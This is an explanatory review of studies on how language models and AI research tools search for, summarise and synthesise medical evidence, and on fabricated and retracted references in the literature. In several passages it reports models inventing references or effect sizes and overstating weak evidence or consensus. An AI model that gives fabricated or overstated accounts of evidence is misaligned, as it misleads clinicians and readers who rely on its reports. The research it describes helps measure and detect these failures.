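Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested language models on synthesising studies without having to search for them. Their test set, MedEvidence, contains 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. For each question, they received the studies behind the reviewers' answer, as full text where the licence allowed and otherwise as abstracts.

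DeepSeek V3 did best of the 25 models, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions (95% confidence interval 56.4 to 68.5), and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Three clinicians who spent about ten minutes per question averaged 71.7%, but they answered only 20 questions each, so their lead over the best models could be due to chance. DeepSeek V3's score fell to 32.4% without the studies, which shows that it used them when it had them.

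One question was whether survival is better when untrained bystanders performing CPR give continuous chest compressions or pause for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference in survival, and a model concluded that there was none. The reviewers pooled the results and found better survival with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The model had in effect counted significant trials instead of combining their numbers. The same approach would fail for drug D, where only one of the three trials is individually significant. The model was prompted to give a rationale and an answer, not a calculation, so a system that passes extracted numbers to a statistics program should avoid this mistake.

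The models also accepted weak evidence too readily, which calculation would not fix. Another question was whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of a particular inflammatory reaction. One study found a higher risk and the other found no significant difference, and a model answered "higher". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases, the diagnosis was subjective, and the people making the diagnosis knew which treatment each patient had received. Models in general seldom chose "uncertain effect" and did worst on questions where it was the right answer. Prompting them to grade each study's design did not solve the problem, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20% with that prompt.

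Conflict between studies seemed to make the task harder. DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers on 92.45% of questions when every study supported the reviewers' answer, but on 41.21% when none did. This comparison is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 also labeled which answer each study supported. When a question has a single study, labeling that study as agreeing with the reviewers is almost the same as answering the question correctly. Two clinicians agreed with the model's labels 74% of the time.

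Models also make errors when there are no conflicting studies to reconcile. None reached 60% accuracy on questions with a single study. One of these questions concerned a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in patients with Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly from its starting level with the drug but not with placebo. The reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference. Every model got this question wrong. DeepSeek V3 reported the trial's results accurately but still concluded that the drug reduced fatigue.

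Polzak and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to fall as the studies got longer, and that increasing model size beyond 70 billion parameters helped little. They conclude that additional medical training does not help and often makes models worse. This is doubtful because each of the four medical models answered in the required format less than 60% of the time, and the scoring counted every incorrectly formatted answer as wrong. Even DeepSeek V3 lost a point for putting the correct answer in bold.

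### Newer models and the open web

The models tested in MedEvidence are now old. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task, in which they also had to find the studies. The questions came from 268 Cochrane reviews published after the models' training data ended. In the main test, a filter blocked those reviews and anything published after them, so that the models could not copy the answers.

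A program split each conclusion into single facts. A language model then compared them with the Cochrane review and produced an F1 score from precision and recall. The precision formula also penalises contradictions:

precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

If a conclusion contains ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts one, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54.

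The best of the eight systems in the original test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, later reached 0.411. A perfect system would probably not score 1, since the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95. A true statement lowers precision if the review does not mention it, and every detail the model leaves out lowers recall, so a score of 0.411 does not mean that 41% of the conclusions were right.

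Across the systems, between 44.8% and 84.0% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Some of these may be errors by the judge, because support was hard to assess, and two doctors labelling facts for precision agreed only 69% of the time. With dozens of facts in a conclusion, many conclusions would appear to contradict the review even if the judge wrongly flagged only a small share of facts.

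Jung and colleagues also read the logs of 20 runs. In 18, the model made mistakes in combining the evidence, such as overstating results described in its sources as "very uncertain" or reporting effect sizes that were not in any source it had retrieved. In six, it had trouble finding or choosing sources. Better search alone would therefore leave errors in most of these runs.

Without the filter, o3-deep-research scored 0.508, partly because it could find the Cochrane review. Finding the review helps a user who wants an answer, and the citation then leads to a passage that states the conclusion. But the score is weak evidence of how the system would handle a question that nobody has reviewed. Access to the reviews also did not guarantee a correct answer. OpenEvidence, the medical tool whose references were all verifiable in the hypospadias test, could access them, yet 50.8% of its conclusions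 contained at least one contradiction.

### Conclusions broader than the studies

A model can also spoil a synthesis before it combines anything, by summarising each study too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

- a result about particular patients becomes a statement about a whole group;
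- a result in the past tense becomes a general statement in the present;
- a finding becomes a recommendation.

In one trial, two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses and the duration.

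Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad statements. For summaries of the same abstracts by four of the newer models, the percentages were:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models generalise more, for unclear reasons. Setting the temperature to zero was associated with fewer broad statements.

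LLaMA's summaries generalised 89% of the time and the abstracts 20%, so the summaries were about four and a half times as likely to generalise. Peters and Chin-Yee describe them as 39 times more likely, but 39 is the odds ratio. Their comparison with experts also reports odds rather than probabilities. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in model summaries of full articles as in summaries written for a medical journal's news service.

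Many of the changes they counted are also mild, such as turning "was associated" into "is associated", and they did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader statement. However, they may be too generous to Claude, which they recommend because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40% of its summaries of the medical abstracts, twice the rate in the abstracts themselves. The model's overall comparison just missed statistical significance (P = 0.064), which is weak evidence that it summarises faithfully.

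Broad summaries are more harmful in a synthesis than on their own. If a system such as PaperQA2 writes its answer from summaries that omit which patients each trial studied, the model writing the answer has no information showing that the trials should not be combined. A specialist quoted in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) had the opposite complaint, that AI summaries seemed to be "cut and pasted" from their references. Such summaries leave the reader to combine the findings, but they are more likely to preserve details such as which patients each trial studied.

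Models that read only abstracts may be more likely to overstate findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a model to rate how strongly different sections of papers from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, including one on healthcare, the discussion was the most cautious section. The model did not write summaries, so the study shows a risk of overconfidence but does not measure how much of it reaches readers.

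A program can flag some overstatements by their wording. The pipeline in *meta-pipe* (2026) searches its drafts for 12 patterns. They include advice to "all patients with cancer" from a study of one type of breast cancer, treatment recommendations with no rating of the evidence, and "no difference in mortality" based on two trials with 200 patients in total. The last is a common mistake in syntheses. Small trials can easily miss a real difference.

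### Plausible claims with an incomplete chain

Some conclusions join several findings into an explanation that no study has tested as a whole. *Claim-Level Transparency Analysis of LLM-Generated Diagnostic Reports* measured how often claims have incomplete evidence, for this or other reasons. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote reports on 36 patients from their blood test results. An automated system extracted 3,035 claims from the reports and searched for scientific evidence. It classed 67.1% of the claims as directly supported, 30.2% as plausible but without a complete chain of evidence, and 2.7% as unsupported.

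In an invented example of a claim that could end up in the middle group, a report states that a patient's low vitamin D worsens her insulin resistance, which causes her fatigue. One study might link vitamin D to insulin resistance and another might link insulin resistance to fatigue, without either showing that low vitamin D causes fatigue, let alone in this patient. Counting unsupported claims would not reveal this gap because each half of the claim has a source.

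The 30.2% depends on what evidence the system could find and how strict its criteria were, so some of these claims may have good evidence that it missed. The reports were also interpretations of individual patients' tests rather than pooled studies, and the rate in evidence syntheses could be quite different. The models' overall support rates were broadly similar, but 61.2% of the claims appeared in only one model's reports, and the models' support ratings for matching claims agreed only weakly (κ = 0.233).

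A report can make such claims easier to audit by citing each step separately and marking the step the model inferred. In the vitamin D example, the reader would see two sourced findings and one untested explanation, instead of a single sentence with two references.

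## Evidence that the report leaves out

Checks on references, quotations and calculations all start from something in the report, but an omission leaves nothing to check. In the example of the imaginary drug D, three trials gave a pooled risk ratio of 0.84 (0.74 to 0.96), so the drug seemed to reduce relapse. Suppose two larger trials found no effect at all, a log risk ratio of 0, and each has a weight of 200. The weighted results of the first three trials add up to −38.75, so the new average is

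(−38.75 + 200 × 0 + 200 × 0) / 625 = −0.062

When the two larger trials are included, the pooled risk ratio becomes 0.94 (0.87 to 1.02), and the trials no longer establish a benefit. A report that left out those two trials could still cite the other three accurately, do the arithmetic correctly, and pass every citation check.

Evidence can go missing in several ways:

- the search never finds a study;
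- the search finds a study, but the system drops it without recording a reason;
- the system has a result that contradicts the conclusion, but the report does not mention it;
- a sentence has no citation, so the reader cannot tell what it rests on.

When a study is missing from the finished report, an auditor needs the record of the run to tell whether the search never found it or the system dropped it.

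### Recall

Researchers measure the completeness of a search by its recall, which medical papers often call sensitivity:

recall = relevant studies found / all relevant studies

Search recall is the share of relevant studies that a search finds, while citation recall is the share of a report's sentences that their citations support. If a search finds one of ten relevant trials and the report cites it faithfully, search recall is 10% and citation recall is 100%. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) gives 90% as the minimum recall for a systematic review's search.

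The denominator is difficult to determine because nobody has a complete list of the relevant studies. Most tests use the studies included in a published systematic review, but reviewers miss studies too. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a system that reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, though some of the extra studies were probably published after the reviews rather than missed by them. After two people had checked the data, results in two reviews became statistically significant with the fuller evidence, and results in one lost significance. A tool can therefore match a published review exactly and still miss evidence that would change the conclusion.

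### A search for 102 known articles

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested AI tools on a literature whose extent they knew. The subject was meteorology. An earlier review had found 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. In July and August 2026, the researchers asked five tools to find every article that uses the phrase:

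| Tool | Articles found, of 102 |
|---|---|
| Codex | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 |
| Claude Code | 15 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 |

Together the tools found 57 articles. Gemini's output gave 35 as the number of articles that had passed its screening but listed only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. Some of those 19 may be among the 45 articles that no tool listed.

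Limited access caused much of the shortfall. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, programs that run on the user's own computer and can use its browser. When a researcher logged in to a university library and ran both again with the same instructions, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. The login gave them subscriptions and also got them past websites that had blocked automated visitors, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Blocking clearly mattered for the 11 articles in American Meteorological Society journals. They are free to read, but Claude Code found none of them before the login because the society's website blocked its requests.

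The tools also found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Some older articles in the journal *Weather* are online only as scanned images, which a text search cannot match. A reader of the finished list would not see these obstacles and might conclude that little was written on the subject before 2020.

Searching for a phrase is harder than most medical searches in one respect. The abstract of a drug trial nearly always names the drug, while 84 of the 102 articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing, often deep in the text. But the tools also did badly on the 18 articles that discuss the plume in substance, finding between 4 and 12 of them. Each tool ran only once per condition, so the ranking could change if the test were repeated.

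### Tests against published medical reviews

Lau and Golder tested Elicit, a commercial research assistant, on four health reviews in early 2025. Elicit selected the 500 papers it rated most relevant to each question and then screened them against the reviewers' criteria. Because Lau and Golder could see the screening decisions, they could separate the studies Elicit never found from those it found and rejected:

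| Review | Eligible studies known | Included by Elicit | Found but rejected | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 16 | 11 | 31 |
| Physical activity | 51 | 13 | 11 | 27 |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 36 | 4 | 12 |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 16 | 8 | 21 |

Elicit's average recall was 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Nearly three quarters of the studies it missed never reached screening. Limited access explains less of the gap here than in the meteorology test, because most of the studies that Elicit never found were in Semantic Scholar, the index it searches. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the reviewers had missed, and it returned far fewer irrelevant papers. About 42% of the studies it included were eligible, while the reviewers screened 154 records for each breast reconstruction paper they kept.

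Other tests of tools against medical reviews also found low recall. In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, Elicit found 26 of the 106 studies included in four glaucoma reviews. Given a PubMed-style query with "OR" and "AND" for one of the reviews, Elicit found none of the 30 included studies. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* reports that ChatGPT found 11 of 23 relevant articles on dental implants, a recall of 47.8%. It took 19 minutes, while the two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarises 18 evaluations of automated search tools, with a median recall of 17% and a range from 0% to 97%. It covers studies found up to October 2025, so it describes older tools.

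Elicit itself has reported a much better result. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, gives an average recall of 95.0% across 888 Cochrane reviews. Four of the eight authors work at Elicit and the other four at Pfizer. Their figure measures the search before any screening. The equivalent figure in Lau and Golder's data is 56%, so the difference in method explains only part of the gap.

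Elicit may have improved, but Tang and colleagues counted only studies with a working DOI, which probably excludes some of the hardest to find. They also don't state how many papers each search returned. The version Lau and Golder tested returned at most 500, while Elicit now advertises searches that gather up to 40,000, and a longer list makes high recall easier. In Tang and colleagues' evaluation, screening kept 96.9% of eligible papers at the abstract stage and 99.5% at the full-text stage. If these rates and the 95% search recall all held for one review, about 92% of its eligible studies would remain (0.95 × 0.969 × 0.995), which would meet the 90% standard. An independent test of the current version would be useful.

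A language model can also write a keyword search for an ordinary database, and anyone can inspect and repeat that search. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested such searches on 81 published reviews. Average recall was 0.62, and 18 of the searches retrieved none of the included studies. A better prompt for breaking each question into patients, treatment, comparison and outcome raised average recall to 0.87 and reduced the complete failures to three. A user with a new question might not notice such a failure, because they would have no list of included studies to check the results against.

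### ChatGPT-5 and four other tools in cardiology

*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite and PubMed on four cardiology topics. Consensus answers questions from research papers, and Scite shows whether later papers support or dispute a finding. Three specialists rated every reference without knowing which tool had found it. They also selected the key references on each topic.

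ChatGPT-5 did best, with 90% of its references rated relevant and a 60% overlap with the key references. Scite did worst, at 20% and 10%. The wording of the prompt made no significant difference. ChatGPT-5 also invented references when asked for long lists on emerging topics, so asking it for more papers to improve recall is risky.

The 90% measures precision and does not show how much ChatGPT-5 missed. The 60% is closer to recall but may be too high, because the specialists seem to have chosen the key references from what the five tools retrieved. If so, a paper that all five missed could not lower any tool's score.

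Among clinical studies, ChatGPT-5's references and those of human systematic reviews overlapped by 42%, and the specialists rated 96% of the shared articles highly relevant. The other 58% appeared in only one of the two sets, which could mean that ChatGPT-5 missed studies, that the reviewers did, or that the reviewers had rejected some of ChatGPT-5's papers for good reasons. The researchers recommend using AI tools alongside database searches, which fits all three explanations.

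### Studies lost after the search

Better search does not improve a report if the system leaves out the relevant articles it finds. Xie and colleagues measured recall at both stages using MetaSyn, a test set they built from published meta-analyses. Their best search put 91.7% of the articles included in the meta-analyses among its top 200 results. Three models, including GPT-5.4, received the titles and abstracts of those 200 results and wrote reports listing the articles they included. These lists contained only 48.4% to 51.2% of the articles included in the meta-analyses.

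The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 only the right articles, and it still listed just 48.0% of them. Reports could be any length, but the three models listed only 10 to 13 articles on average, while the reviews had an average of 19.5 in the collection. Short lists explain only part of the low recall, because when the researchers put the right articles at the top of the 200 and took the first 12, recall was 74.4%. The model must have rejected many articles it had room for, perhaps because an abstract often doesn't show whether a study meets the criteria.

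Two systems that search repeatedly before writing, as deep research products do, listed only about five articles per report. About three quarters of those were right, so a reader who checked the references would get a good impression of both systems, but recall was only 30.3% for one and 27.2% for the other.

### Contrary results and uncited sentences

Even a system that has all the evidence can give a one-sided account of it. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked each for a synthesis. Two experts scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Both rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. The expert who had not worked on the original review gave accuracy scores of 3.6 to 3.8 and insight scores of 2.3 to 2.5, and described the output as "fine, but quite uninsightful". The other expert, who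 had led that review, was more generous, and the two ranked the tools differently.

The low marks for insight may be partly due to the prompt, which penalized unsupported statements and never asked for interpretation. Both experts also noticed that all three tools overstated the agreement when asked where the literature agrees. The prompt can't explain this, because it prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. One tool still claimed "absolute consensus", which would give a reader no reason to look for dissenting papers.

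A user can also cause this problem by asking a leading question. Booth, in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification*, asked Claude for a short review demonstrating that eating eggs is good for hair loss. Without direct evidence, Claude argued from the nutrients in eggs, and it gave no references. It is better to ask a neutral question and then search separately for evidence against each main conclusion. Finding nothing in that second search is only weak evidence that nothing exists, since the systems in the TREC track were very poor at finding contradicting abstracts.

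Uncited sentences are easier to find, because a program can list them. But a check that starts from the citations will skip them, so citing less can raise a report's score. In systems with several agents, a source may be lost when one agent summarises another's work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each sentence without a supporting citation to the agent that caused the fault. In two systems with stronger models, the main problem was citation errors by the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. A system with a smaller model invented content at every stage. Fixes based on these findings raised citation recall by only 5 percentage points.

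### Known studies and exclusion logs

An auditor can test a search by checking whether it finds studies that certainly belong in the report, taken from an older review or suggested by a specialist. The test is valid only if the user keeps these studies out of the prompt and the tool does not find the list itself. Al Kalbani and colleagues discarded a sixth tool's search because it had used the public dataset containing the answers.

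Ten known studies are too few to show that a search has high recall, because a search with a true recall of 74% would still find all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). To be similarly confident that recall is at least 90%, the auditor needs 29 known studies, and the search has to find all of them. Even then, the test may overestimate recall, because specialists usually remember the famous studies, which are also the easiest to find.

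An auditor needs a log of the studies that the system found but excluded. Xue and colleagues observe that deep research tools do not record these exclusions. Elicit's systematic review product now stores a reason and supporting quotations for every screening decision. Lau and Golder's test shows why this detail is useful. The version of Elicit they used scored each paper against the inclusion criteria. It rejected one breast reconstruction study that met all the criteria because the study scored 4.8 and the cut-off was "greater than 4.8", but it included other studies with the same score. In another review, it scored two copies of the same article differently and included only one.

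An auditor can check a random sample of the log instead of reading all of it. If 100 records sampled from 400 exclusions include two eligible studies, the system probably excluded about eight in total. Because that estimate rests on only two errors, the true number could be several times higher or not much more than two. The log doesn't list studies that the search never returned, which were the larger group of missed studies in all four of Lau and Golder's reviews.

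### Estimating the missing studies from two searches

Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many studies both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose one search finds 40 eligible studies, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The first search found 20 of the second's 30 studies, so its recall seems to be about two thirds. If 40 studies are two thirds of the total, the total is 60. In general,

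estimated total = (found by search 1 × found by search 2) / found by both

= (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together, the two searches found 50 different studies (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are missing. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for the total of about 50 to 70. It also requires removing ineligible papers first, because they would inflate the counts.

In Lau and Golder's breast reconstruction review, the reviewers' search found 41 eligible papers, Elicit included 16, and 12 were in both. The formula gives about 55 eligible papers in total. Only 45 are known, so around ten may still be missing. The reviewers' recall would then be about 75%, rather than the 91% that Lau and Golder calculated from the known papers alone.

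The formula assumes that the second search is just as likely to find a study the first one missed as a study the first one found. In practice, some studies are easier than others for any search to find, such as recent, free articles with the expected words in the title. Both searches tend to find these, and the large overlap makes the searches look more complete than they are, while studies that neither search can reach do not affect the estimate.

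The meteorology test shows how large the error can be. Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. All five tools together found 57, so at least 25 articles must have been found by both Codex and ChatGPT Deep Research, and the formula gives a total of at most 67. The true total was 102. An auditor would have concluded that the two searches missed at most about ten articles, but they missed at least 45. Both tools ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and paywalls probably stopped both from reading many of the same articles.

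Tools from different companies are not necessarily independent. Booth points out that Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all rely heavily on Semantic Scholar, so a paper missing from that index may be missing from all three. Repeating a search with the same tool is no safer, because every run will miss a paper behind a paywall. The runs look independent because their reports vary. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that deep research tools gave markedly different reports each time they received the same prompt.

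Searches of different sources can produce the opposite error, because their small overlap makes the estimate too high. In the fertility review, none of the four trials that only Elicit found was in MEDLINE or Embase, the two main medical databases. For an audit, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate, since it prompts another search. An audit could sensibly pair a keyword search of medical databases with a search that follows references from known studies. Booth adds that AI search tools tend to miss reports published outside journals, such as those in the World Health Organization's repository, so these need a separate search.

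## When the cited source is itself unreliable

A system can find every relevant study, cite each one accurately and combine the results without error, yet still reach a wrong conclusion because some of the studies are unreliable. A journal may have retracted a trial after the system saved its copy, or a review article may rely on papers that do not exist. The usual checks, that the PMID leads to the right paper and that the paper supports the claim, will not reveal these problems.

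### Retracted studies

A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper because of an honest mistake or misconduct. The paper usually stays online, labeled as retracted, but older copies, including those in a system's library or a model's training text, don't have the label.

Suppose a journal retracts trial 1 of the imaginary drug D, which had the strongest result of the original three. The weighted average of the other two is

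(100 × −0.10 + 25 × 0.05) / 125 = −0.07

The pooled risk ratio changes from 0.84 (0.74 to 0.96) to 0.93 (0.78 to 1.11), so the trials no longer establish a benefit. A report that cites an older meta-analysis of the three trials has the same problem, but it is harder to detect because the meta-analysis itself has not been retracted, and looking up its PMID reveals nothing wrong. The auditor also has to look up the trials it included.

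Human authors often miss retractions. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found that only about 5% of the passages citing a biomedical paper after its retraction acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared.

Models trained on this literature may do no better. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise disputed articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. This is weak evidence about current tools that search a database, because the model was small and is now old, and it rated papers rather than writing a synthesis.

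Such tools can easily check for retractions by looking up every DOI in a public database from Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. Crossref distributes the database. But a retraction may come years after a paper appears. The journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 during an investigation into suspected fraud, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). A report finished that September could have cited any of them and passed the check. Clarivate had removed the journal from its citation index, Web of Science, in May 2025. That was an earlier warning, but it applied to the whole journal, including any sound papers. A system should therefore record when it checked for retractions and repeat the check whenever someone reuses the report.

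### Paper mills

Many unreliable papers have no retraction notice. Some come from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship slots and fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers on which at least one author listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an affiliation. The network is an authorship-for-sale scheme whose name began to appear on papers in 2019. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. A model that cites one of those guidelines may therefore pass on a finding from one of these papers without citing the paper itself.

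*Beyond Retractions* (2026), a case study of the same network, adds that authors in the network cited one another and credited a fake funder. Mutual citation could mislead AI tools in particular, because some, such as OpenScholar, favour highly cited papers. Retractions cover only part of the network's output, so a retraction check will miss the rest.

If someone bought a place on a study's author list, at least one person vouching for the data may have had nothing to do with them, though this does not prove that the data are false. Reviewers who are unsure about such a study can calculate the pooled result with and without it and report both.

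### The Lancet audit

Real papers can also contain fabricated references. *Fabricated citations*, a research letter by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (*The Lancet*, May 2026), measured how often this happens in 2.47 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers.

According to CIDRAP, the audit used a program to fetch the record for each reference's PMID and compare it with the details in the reference. Several filters removed false alarms, and the remaining mismatches were checked against PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four listed it, and as a reference error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong.

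Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated, in 2,810 papers. That is only one reference in 24,000, but the share of affected papers rose steeply:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The method's precision was 91%, so around 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged as fabricated may be real. The magazine Practical Neurology points out that nobody measured the method's recall, so the number of fabricated references it missed is unknown.

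Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two fabricated references. In one of the worst cases, a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and each named real urologists and fitted the paper's narrow topic. Two authors published 11 papers together in one surgical journal that year, with 15 fabricated references on subjects such as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. The team considered this pattern consistent with a paper mill. The audit could not establish what caused any particular fabrication, but the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have reached print.

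Review articles were affected 57% more often than other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000). This matters for AI-written syntheses because a review mostly reports other people's findings. A trial of drug D with a fabricated reference in its introduction may still have sound results, although the error is a reason to read the rest more carefully. But if a review states that drug D halves relapse in adolescents and cites a paper that does not exist, the statement has no known evidence behind it. If a model then cites the review for that statement, the citation will pass an existence check, a quotation check and a verifier. An auditor would find the gap only by looking up the review's own reference.

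### A much higher estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and reached a much larger total. They estimate that in 2025 alone, 146,932 hallucinated references entered PubMed Central and three preprint archives: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

They took 111 million references from papers dated 2020 to 2025 and searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1%. A language model then removed references to non-academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar.

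Some real references always remain unmatched, for instance because a journal is obscure. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the unmatched rate before ChatGPT and attributed the later excess to language models, rather than treating every unmatched reference as fabricated. In a hypothetical example, if 1.00% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.27% in 2025, then 1,270 of 100,000 references from 2025 would be unmatched. About 270 of those would be hallucinated, but it would not be possible to tell which ones.

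By August 2025, the estimated excess was:

| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

The figure for PubMed Central comes from a 10% random sample of its recent papers. The annual total is based on the assumption that the trends continued to December.

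### Why the two audits disagree

The estimate for PubMed Central in that single month is twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years. The rates per reference also differ by a factor of about 20. At the end of 2025, the Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With an average of 39 references checked per paper, that is about 1.3 per 10,000 references, compared with 27 per 10,000 (0.27%) for Zhao and colleagues.

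Much of the gap probably comes from references the Lancet audit did not check. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that the team kept only references with a PMID, which excluded 23% of them. Publishers' software often adds PMIDs by searching for each reference in PubMed. That search will find no record for a paper that does not exist, so fabricated references should be much more common among those without a PMID. To account for the whole gap, about 1.1% of the excluded references would have to be fabricated, which seems plausible.

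The audits are also prone to different errors. The Lancet team wanted a list of specific references that they could defend, so they filtered out doubtful cases and must have missed some fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues wanted a total, and their method also counts the effect of anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022. For example, indexes may not yet include some of the newest papers, and authors in 2025 cite more of those than authors in 2020 could.

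There is good evidence that language models cause much of the excess. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, and so did subfields of arXiv where such writing was common (r = 0.44). Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound because they counted only faults in the title. The Lancet count seems far too low as an estimate of the total. The higher estimate seems closer, but it could be much too high or too low.

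Someone correcting the literature needs the Lancet list because the other method doesn't identify individual references. The higher estimate is more useful for judging how often a cited paper will contain a fabricated reference.

The audits all found that fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. A system therefore cannot avoid most fabricated references by rejecting obviously bad papers.

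Choosing higher-impact journals does not help much either. Hallucination rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, but showed no steady trend in between.

### How invented references survive review

Peer reviewers and editors remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Journals may do somewhat better than this suggests, because the comparison excludes preprints they rejected. They may also do worse, because authors may have dropped some references for unrelated reasons, such as shortening a section.

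Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. The hallucination rate in 30,981 rejected manuscripts reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators evidently reject many of the papers with the most nonexistent references for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references passed moderation.

A fabricated reference can start to look real once a published paper cites it, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. Their method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so a fabricated reference that enough authors copied would pass. An existence check should therefore require a record supplied by a publisher, either directly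 or through an index, and treat an entry known only from citations as unconfirmed.

These false entries could also mislead AI tools that search the web. So far, there is less evidence that models learn published fabrications in training. In the test of 26 models without search, the new references hardly ever matched the published fabrications they replaced.

### Official health reports

Fabricated references have also appeared in government documents, which readers and search tools may treat as especially trustworthy. In May 2025, the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not seem to exist. One reference listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on adolescent anxiety that she had not written. The White House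 blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version.

A language model asked about children's health might well retrieve such a report and cite it accurately. If it retrieved the first version, a reader who follows the link will find a different reference list and will need a saved copy to check what the model was given.

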